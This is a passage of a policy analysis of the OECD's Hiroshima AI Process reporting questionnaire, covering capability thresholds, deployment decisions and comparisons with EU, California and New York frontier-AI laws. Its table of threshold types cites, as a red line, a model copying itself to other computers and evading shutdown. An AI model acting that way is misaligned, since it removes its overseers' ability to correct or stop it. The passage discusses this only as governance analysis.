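The box in question 1 partly makes up for this. If a developer leaves it empty and then describes a committee under 1A, a careful reader can consider the two answers together. Cohere, which has no capability thresholds, may be the most interesting case among the reporting companies. METR notes that Cohere's framework emphasises risks in particular fields of use more than catastrophes.

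### Who decides on a release?

Question 2A, which had no equivalent in version 1, covers how organisations decide whether to deploy a model or system. The OECD asks who has the authority to decide, what evidence and criteria they need, how far they can rely on the test results, who has to approve, and which safeguards must be in place first.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision authority. Question 2A directly addresses decision authority, and a company with a clear procedure can answer it in a paragraph.

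Other organisations can also answer the question. The hospital could write that its medical director decides after a two-month trial in which nurses compare the summaries with the original files, and that the data protection officer must approve the decision. An employee who knew the trial had lasted two weeks could show that the answer was false.

But 2A covers only the decision to deploy, and a model can cause damage before that, in the laboratory. A developer doesn't have to say under 2A who may stop a training run. It also doesn't have to say who decides whether its own engineers may use an unreleased model, unless it counts such internal use as deployment.

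The OECD also doesn't connect 2A to the thresholds in 1A. Its examples of evidence include performance, security, fairness, privacy and outside testing, but not whether a model has crossed a threshold. Companies can therefore still describe their thresholds and their response to test results separately, as they did in the first round. The OECD could have improved 2A by asking what happens to the release if a model has crossed one of the thresholds in 1A and the safeguards aren't ready.

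In question 2B, which covers the period after release, organisations explain how they use incident reports, including those from other organisations, to reassess risks and trigger corrections.

### What the form asks about publishing a framework

The Code's fifth action calls on organisations to publish their risk-management policies. Version 2.0 of the questionnaire reduces this to a checkbox. Under question 15, organisations say whether they publish reports or technical documents on their advanced AI systems, and under 15.A they tick what these contain, with "Risk management policies" first on the list. Organisations that tick any item should also provide links, so readers can at least find the policy.

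The same list mentions thresholds again, but groups them with other information in a single box. That box covers capabilities, behaviours and limitations, including suitable and unsuitable uses "or indicative thresholds associated with systemic risks". A company can tick it whether it has published all its thresholds or only a page on its chatbot's limitations, and readers have to follow the links to find out which. The OECD also asks what is available for "any" of the organisation's products, so good documentation for one model is enough to tick the box.

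Question 21 is more useful. Organisations tick which bodies take part in managing AI risks, from the board to an independent advisory body. Under 21.A they explain which of these bodies advise and which decide, who is finally accountable, and how often they update their policies. A company that answers both 2A and 21.A properly will name who makes decisions about individual releases and who makes them for the whole organisation.

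The OECD doesn't ask a company what has changed in its policy, or whether anyone outside the company has checked that it follows its own framework. Three months before version 2.0 of the questionnaire appeared, Anthropic withdrew its unconditional promise to pause. A company that drops such a promise can accurately report that it updates its policy several times a year, and readers may take this as a good sign.

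### Where the questions came from

The OECD added thresholds without announcing them. OECD (2026) listed the main changes as simpler reporting, separate roles, links to the OECD's catalogue of tools and metrics, and newer technologies such as agents. It also mentioned aligning the form with "voluntary commitments", which, judging by the wording of 1A, almost certainly included the Seoul commitments.

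OECD staff had also been studying thresholds since before version 1 opened. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi et al., 2025) reports on an expert survey and a public consultation from August to October 2024. Three of its six authors worked at the OECD. One of them, Karine Perset, co-wrote the OECD's analysis of the first reports, and another, Eunseo Choi, has since helped analyse the reports on version 2.0.

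The researchers invited 379 people, 268 from the OECD's own network of AI experts and 111 other AI researchers, and 166 took part. Participants rated up to 98 statements on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The survey distinguished four main kinds of threshold:

| Kind | What defines it | An illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Risk threshold | How likely a harm is and how severe | At most a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of an accident that kills 1,000 people |
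| Capability threshold | What a model can do, together with adequate safeguards | Able to guide a beginner through making a known weapon, so filters must block such requests |
| Red line | An ability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards | Able to copy itself to other computers and evade shutdown |
| Training compute threshold | The computing power used in training | A set number of calculations |

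Participants broadly agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that outsiders should be able to verify them, and that different kinds of threshold should serve different purposes. They thought not all thresholds should be based on the model, which fits the choice the OECD now offers in 1A. They also noted a conflict of interest, since a company may underestimate a risk to stay below its own threshold.

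The experts disagreed about how to justify a particular threshold, how many levels there should be and what part computing power should play, although most thought that computing power alone couldn't show that a risk was unacceptable. Most agreed that a company should publicly disclose when a model crosses a threshold and inform the people most concerned, but they had no common view of what else the company should do. The OECD did not include a question about crossed thresholds, although it had expert support for one.

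The survey can't show that experts want thresholds. As Schuett and colleagues acknowledge, it never directly asked whether thresholds are suitable for governing AI and may have implied that they are. Some participants raised doubts about this unprompted. More than half of those invited didn't take part, and people who dislike thresholds may have been less inclined to spend time on 98 statements about them.

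The OECD and the UK's AI Security Institute then organised a discussion at the Paris summit in February 2025. People from the nuclear and aviation industries met representatives of Google DeepMind, Meta, SaferAI, the EU's AI Office and others. Aviation has the kind of numerical risk threshold that AI lacks. The American regulator wants failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely to happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. For an aircraft type that flies 50 million hours a year in total, that means one such failure in 20 years.

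Several participants doubted that anyone could calculate such a figure for frontier AI, because the systems are new, keep changing and have countless uses. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. Capabilities are easier to test than overall risk. Participants observed that developers often set thresholds for the same three areas: weapons, cybersecurity and autonomy. The OECD later used these three, in the same order, as its examples in question 1.

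This work came too late for version 1. The G7 agreed on the first questionnaire at the end of 2024, only weeks after the survey closed, according to *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), a guide from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications for organisations that want to report. When the first reports arrived, four large developers had described their thresholds without being asked. By early 2026 the OECD had a common vocabulary, an international commitment whose wording it could borrow, and evidence that companies could answer questions about thresholds. In March, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026) invited organisations to join a pilot of the new form. Organisations from seven countries took part.

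The OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, by Charbel-Raphael Ségerie and Jonathan Salter, describes how CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, compared version 2.0 of the questionnaire with the EU's AI Act and its code of practice. CeSIA found that 80% of the questions cover matters that the EU rules also address, and that 58% of those, or about 46% of all the questions, match the rules strongly or partly. A frontier developer that already has to follow the EU rules can therefore reuse much of what it has prepared for them, and has less excuse for a vague answer about thresholds.

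### From the most advanced developers to everyone

While the questions moved closer to frontier practice, the intended respondents moved away from it.

| Date | Text | Who it is for |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | The Code | Organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems |
| October 2023 | Guiding Principles | Organisations that develop or use those systems |
| December 2023 | Second version of the principles | All AI actors |
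| February 2025 | Version 1 of the questionnaire | Developers according to the title, but almost any developer or deployer in practice |
| 2025 | Canadian toolkit | Small and medium-sized firms that use AI |
| May 2026 | Version 2.0 | Model developers, application developers, deployers and others, of any size |

The OECD said at the launch that the revision would extend the questionnaire's reach "beyond large model developers". Canada had already worked towards this during its G7 presidency with a toolkit, which Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications summarises in its guide. The toolkit identifies three of the Code's actions as especially hard for small firms: finding and reducing risks, dealing with problems after release, and helping to develop technical standards. For a small firm, the first of these essentially means thinking carefully about what could go wrong in each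 task before it starts using an AI system. This is good advice, but it is very different from testing whether a new model could help someone make nerve agents.

In version 2.0, the OECD uses symbols to show which roles each question is recommended for. It recommends only one numbered question, on the sources of training data, to model developers alone. It recommends question 1, which includes the box for thresholds and the follow-up on unreasonable risks, to all three roles. A restaurant chain with a booking assistant therefore starts with the same question as a laboratory training a frontier model.

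Many organisations adapt powerful models or connect them to tools, which can create dangers that the original developer never tested for. These organisations benefit from deciding in advance when they will stop and think. But "threshold" now covers answers as different as a laboratory's test of a model's weapons skills and a restaurant's rule that a manager must approve refunds above €100. If the OECD reports that most organisations use thresholds, readers will need to know which kind.

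### Who pledged and who reported

By the launch, 57 organisations had pledged to complete the new form, according to the Japanese ministry. They include OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and Mistral AI, IT service firms such as Capgemini and Sopra Steria, the French research organisation CEA and many small French companies. The launch took place in Paris during France's G7 presidency.

The OECD had asked for reports by 1 September and had published 35 on version 2.0 by the end of November. Ten came from France, up from none in 2025. Eight came from Japan and seven from the United States. None came from Italy or the United Kingdom.

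Pledges were a poor guide to who would report. Only about 20 of the organisations on the launch list had reported by then, and Amazon, Mistral AI, Capgemini, SoftBank and Zalando were among those that had not. More than a dozen organisations that were not on the list also reported, including Anthropic, NTT and Hitachi. Google reported as well, so the new questions on thresholds have reached four of the five frontier developers from the first round.

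Anthropic had connected capability thresholds to the Hiroshima Code before the OECD added them to the questionnaire. Its *Voluntary Commitments* names the Code alongside the Seoul commitments in connection with the company's safety policies, and describes capability thresholds that lead to required safeguards.

The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December, covers 31 organisations. Of these, 26 build or use AI agents, and 20 of the 26 report specific ways of finding the risks that agents bring, which leaves six that do not. The questionnaire's boxes make it possible to count those six, which nobody could have done reliably from the essay answers of 2025.

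Only eight of the 26 describe assessing the whole system around an agent, including the tools it can use, the data it can reach and the other systems it connects to. One of the firms that look beyond the model has fewer than ten employees and checks each AI tool for what the tool can reach and "what it could do without human action". The firm can do this without a laboratory, although the question is close to the one a frontier laboratory asks about a new model.

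## Do the Code and the reports constrain anyone?

No authority can fine a company for ignoring the Code or declining to fill in the OECD's questionnaire. Both texts could constrain developers indirectly if governments copied them into their own rules, customers wrote them into contracts, or companies changed their habits while answering the questions. Japan has done the most to bring this about, but the Code remains advice there. The European Union, California and New York have passed binding rules for frontier developers, but they took their central idea from the companies' own frameworks.

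### Japan recommends the Code

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry included the whole Code, with all eleven actions, in their *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026), published on 31 March. Developers of advanced AI systems are "encouraged to refer" to it. The ministries copied the text without adapting it, keeping the missing comma in "design acquisition, or use", and their English version has page numbers from the original file in the middle of sentences.

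The ministries also write that developers who build advanced systems in compliance with the Code are "expected to participate" in the reporting framework. Read literally, this expectation does not apply to developers who ignore the Code.

In an outline of an earlier version, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications presented the Hiroshima principles as guidance for businesses "involved in advanced AI systems" and mentioned the Code in connection with matters "to be observed" when developing such systems. Version 1.2 applies the principles to businesses involved in "all AI systems", but only encourages developers of advanced systems to consult the Code. The scope of the principles is clearly wider, though the softer verb for the Code may be the translator's choice.

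The guidelines have no legal force, but they increasingly work as de facto standards in Japan, according to the *AI Blockchain IoT Newsletter* (2026) from the Japanese law firm Kitahama Partners. The ministries rely on the same kind of informal pressure, warning that a business may lose opportunities if society considers its efforts insufficient. They chose this approach because laws lag behind the technology and detailed rules might inhibit innovation. Such pressure can work well on privacy or biased hiring software, because customers and employees notice failures, but it is weaker on tests for dangerous abilities, which hardly anyone outside the laboratory sees.

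In February 2024, Japan's governing Liberal Democratic Party proposed going further. Its proposed law would have required developers of foundation models with a large influence on society to take seven measures, including outside checks for vulnerabilities and disclosure of their models' specifications. Habuka and Socol de la Osa thought the Code could help put those measures into practice. Japan's 2025 AI law imposes no such measures and has no fines. Under Article 13, the government issues guidance instead.

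That guidance is the Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters' *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* (2025), adopted on 19 December. It is not legally binding, as Chambers and Partners' *AI Regulation in Japan* confirms. A footnote lists the Code as one example of the international norms businesses should use. In another footnote, the government suggests that companies manage their AI risks using the reporting framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within organisations. It adds that companies can expect higher corporate value and a competitive advantage if they publicise these efforts.

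A third footnote repeats the Code's call for internal and independent external testing and describes such testing as "desirable" for any kind of AI. The safety section mentions cyberattacks, fraud, invented facts, bias and disinformation, but not weapons or models that copy themselves. A laboratory could therefore claim to follow the guideline without testing whether its model helps people make a biological weapon. The business guidelines at least reprint the Code's full list of risks.

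### Buying AI for the government

A government can make a voluntary text compulsory for its suppliers by buying only from those that follow it. In May 2025, Japan adopted rules for how its government buys and uses generative AI. The OECD's *Guideline for Japanese Government's Procurements and Utilizations of Generative AI* (2026), an entry in its database of national policies, says that officials consulted the results of the Hiroshima process, among other sources, when writing the rules.

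Each ministry must appoint a chief AI officer, assess the risks of every generative AI system and use check sheets when it buys one. The officer decides whether a project is high-risk, considering who will use the system, what work they will use it for, whether it handles confidential or personal data, and whether staff review its output. High-risk projects go to a government-wide advisory board. The rules exclude systems that handle classified or national security information. By September 2025 all 25 national ministries had begun to use generative AI, so the rules affect a sizeable market.

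The Japanese text of version 2.0, from June 2026, is labelled "Normative", so officials must comply with it when they set up and manage government systems. This is the firmest rule linked to the Hiroshima process, but it binds government buyers. The OECD's description mentions no requirement that suppliers follow the Code or submit a report. If ministries bought only from developers with an up-to-date report, companies such as SoftBank would have a commercial reason to renew theirs.

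### The Friends Group and its partners

Governments join the Friends Group to show support for the "spirit" of the Hiroshima process, and they don't have to change any law. Companies and other organisations can join its Partners' Community on similar terms. In March 2026 the Friends Group had 66 member countries and regions, and the Partners' Community had 38 members. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026) records that 34 of the 66 attended that month's meeting in Tokyo, where they announced an action plan.

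Terakawa (2026), in *Understanding the Hiroshima AI Process*, sees the plan from the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) as a shift from setting principles to putting them into practice. The plan consists mostly of workshops, courses, websites and studies, all voluntary. Several companies simply described what they were already doing. The software firm Autodesk counted more than 40 documents on AI features in its products, and the telephone company KDDI listed a website it already runs. Anthropic wrote that it publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy and uses the OECD's questionnaire to report on how it applies the policy. In its 2025 report, it had mostly referred readers to its own website.

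Some of the projects could still affect later rules. Singapore and Japan plan to compare the Code with the AI guide of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). The comparison could help companies that work under both. SaferAI, the nonprofit whose researchers scored the companies' frameworks, offered a workshop on modelling large-scale risks from frontier AI. But the plan does not require developers to test their models or governments to check them.

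Partners don't have to fill in the questionnaire. CAIDP lists IBM and Adobe as partners, but neither has a report on the OECD's website. G7 ministers have mainly encouraged more organisations to take part. In December 2025 they noted "the interest in its continued uptake" and asked the OECD to make the reports easier to understand, according to CAIDP.

### Rules with penalties

The European Union, California and New York instead specify by law which developers must have a framework, and set penalties for those that do not comply. The EU's AI Act imposes the duties, and its Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet them. California passed SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and amendments have since brought it close to California's law. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

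| Text | Who is covered | What they publish | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima Code | Developers of "advanced" systems, by their own judgement | Transparency reports and risk-management policies, as a recommendation | Nobody | None |
| OECD questionnaire, version 2.0 | Eligible organisations that volunteer | Their answers, at least every 12 months | The OECD, but only for eligibility, completeness and working links | Possible removal from the list |
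| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ calculations in training | Summaries of the framework and of reports on models, where needed to manage the risks; the AI Office gets fuller versions | The European Commission's AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ calculations and yearly revenue above $500 million | Their framework, and a report with each new frontier model | The attorney general; the state's emergency office receives incident reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
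| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California | An office in the Department of Financial Services; the attorney general | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

All three decide who is covered by the amount of computing used in training, a measure the G7 avoided. It is crude, but a company can't escape coverage by deciding that other models are more advanced or by declining to volunteer. Meta has never submitted a Hiroshima report and refused to sign the European Code of Practice, but it must still meet the AI Act's duties and show in some other way that it does.

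The laws make different demands on the framework itself. In California, a company has to describe the thresholds it uses to recognise dangerous abilities, how it reduces the risks, and how it handles risks from models that only its own staff use. It then has to follow what it wrote. The state doesn't set the thresholds. A company may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

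Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what would count as violating one's own framework. The attorney general could bring a case against a company that breaks a precise promise, but would find it very hard to show a violation if the company wrote only that it "may consider" a delay. Companies therefore have the same reason to stay vague as they do under the Code's fifth action, except that they now also risk a fine.

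The EU reduces this problem by specifying more of what a framework must contain. Companies that sign the Code of Practice have to define measurable levels of risk based on their models' capabilities, say which risks they accept, and explain what they will do if a model exceeds what they accept. The EU's penalties are also much larger than California's. For a company with a yearly turnover of €20 billion, a 3% fine is €600 million, roughly 600 times California's maximum for a single violation. The Commission has been able to impose such fines since August 2026.

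A Hiroshima report doesn't satisfy any of these laws. The OECD states that taking part does not constitute "compliance with, or equivalence to, other frameworks". Companies can reuse what they wrote, but they still have to submit the documents that each law requires.

The OECD could only take a company off its list for filing a false report, but the company could face legal consequences in California. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The rule also covers statements outside the documents that the state requires. If a large developer told the OECD that it tests every model to see whether it could help someone make biological weapons, but had skipped the tests, the attorney general could plausibly act on that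 answer.

### Did the lawmakers use the Hiroshima texts?

In the findings at the start of SB 53, California's lawmakers acknowledge that major developers had already made it an industry practice to publish frontier frameworks, but say that not all of them reported enough. The law makes this practice compulsory. New York's amended act follows California's, so it is also indirectly based on the companies' practice. Stelling and colleagues likewise write that legislation uses the companies' frameworks "as a source and point of reference".

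Both SB 53 and the European Code of Practice require thresholds or risk levels tied to a model's capabilities. The Hiroshima Code has none, and the OECD questionnaire had none when these two texts appeared in 2025. Lawmakers could have found such thresholds or levels in Anthropic's policy of September 2023, the British guide of October 2023 or the Seoul commitments of May 2024, but not in anything the G7 had agreed under the Hiroshima process.

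The case is less clear for the rest of the European rules. The AI Act calls for codes of practice that take international approaches into account, and Habuka and Socol de la Osa saw this as an opportunity to bring in the Hiroshima Code, which the EU had helped to write. But the overlap that CeSIA found between version 2.0 and the European rules can't show which text influenced the other, because testing, incident reports and security appear in almost every document on AI risk. The Hiroshima process may have helped European officials to agree on such general subjects, but it can't have given them the capability-based framework.

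### A common reference for the G7?

Habuka and Socol de la Osa proposed in 2024 that the G7 countries use the Code as a common reference for their rules. Most of the companies that build advanced AI are based in G7 countries, so compatible rules would spare these companies from repeating the same work. A country could cite the Code in its legislation, copy its contents, or adjust particular rules to match it. The researchers didn't expect the resulting laws to be identical.

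They also described how the Code could matter without any new law. A company might follow it because it expected regulation, a customer might write it into a contract, and a court might consider it when deciding whether a developer had been careless. For example, a hospital could require its supplier to protect model weights as Action 6 describes. If the supplier then gave hundreds of employees free access to the weights, the hospital could sue for breach of contract, even though the Code is voluntary. The argument is sound in principle, but the researchers name no contract or judgment that has used the Code this way.

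They identified an opening in each legal system. Most of these have since closed or led elsewhere.

| G7 member | Opening in 2024 | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | A bill on high-impact AI systems | The bill lapsed in January 2025, when the session of Parliament ended |
| European Union, including France, Germany and Italy | Codes of practice under the AI Act | A Code of Practice built around risk levels that the Hiroshima Code lacks |
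| Japan | A proposed law for developers of influential models | A law without those duties, and non-binding guidelines that cite the Code |
| United Kingdom | Planned rules for very capable general-purpose systems | No such law by the end of 2025 |
| United States | Guidance under a presidential order, and more than 35 draft bills on reducing AI risks | President Trump revoked the order in January 2025; California and New York passed their own laws |

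Japan is thus the only member that has clearly taken up the proposal, and only in its weakest form. Even this was partly under way before the researchers wrote, since they noted that Japan's guidelines already included the Hiroshima principles in 2024.

They also proposed a more specific second version of the Code. Besides the definitions and risk categories discussed earlier, they wanted standard formats for transparency and incident reports, certification of high-risk systems, repeated audits, and ways for injured people to get compensation. The G7 calls the Code a living document, but the text Japan reprinted in March 2026 was unchanged from October 2023.

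The OECD has carried out a small part of this programme through the questionnaire. The tick boxes in version 2.0 make reports more uniform, and the separate roles bring in organisations that only use AI, as the researchers had also suggested. Certification, audits and compensation would require a body that can inspect companies or order them to pay, and the OECD can do neither.

### Public relations or preparation?

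A cynic would call the reports unverified advertising, and the Japanese government itself recommends reporting partly for its effect on a company's value. Defenders reply that reporting prepares companies for regulation and spreads good habits.

The claim that reporting prepares organisations for binding laws is weakest for the frontier developers. The five that reported in 2025 already had frameworks of the kind the laws now require, so their earlier work prepared them rather than the reporting. Most of the other reporting organisations could learn more from the questionnaire, but a telephone company or a school doesn't train models large enough to fall under SB 53 or the EU's rules on systemic risk. Some of them may benefit when they have to comply with other laws, such as the EU's rules for high-risk uses of AI.

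The claim about habits is more convincing, though the evidence for it is mostly what participants told researchers. Settling who is responsible for AI can prevent ordinary failures, such as a customer service system that nobody monitors because each of two departments thought the other was doing it. This is more than public relations, but it is a modest result for a process that began with the most advanced AI systems.

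No public evidence shows that a developer tested a model more thoroughly, delayed a release or added a safeguard because of the Code or the questionnaire. Better-documented changes have other causes. OpenAI interrupted work on Astra because the model might have crossed a threshold in the company's own framework. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet California's law. Two months later it withdrew its unconditional promise to pause, although it had endorsed the Code and submitted a report. Neither the Code nor the questionnaire gave anyone a way to object, because the G7 never asked for such a promise and the OECD doesn't assess policy changes.

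Researchers could look for smaller effects by comparing the answers of the 16 organisations that have now reported twice. If an organisation's second report described a new testing procedure, that wouldn't prove the questionnaire had led to it, because the law, competitors or an accident might explain it equally well. But researchers could ask the organisation when and why it introduced the procedure, and the answers would be better evidence than its opinion on whether reporting had been useful.

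There is also no sign that the OECD has enforced its rule on yearly reports. By December 2026, all nine first-round organisations that had not reported again were overdue, but the OECD's list did not mark them as such. The OECD could label their old reports "lapsed" and still keep them online, which is useful because readers can hold companies to what they once wrote.
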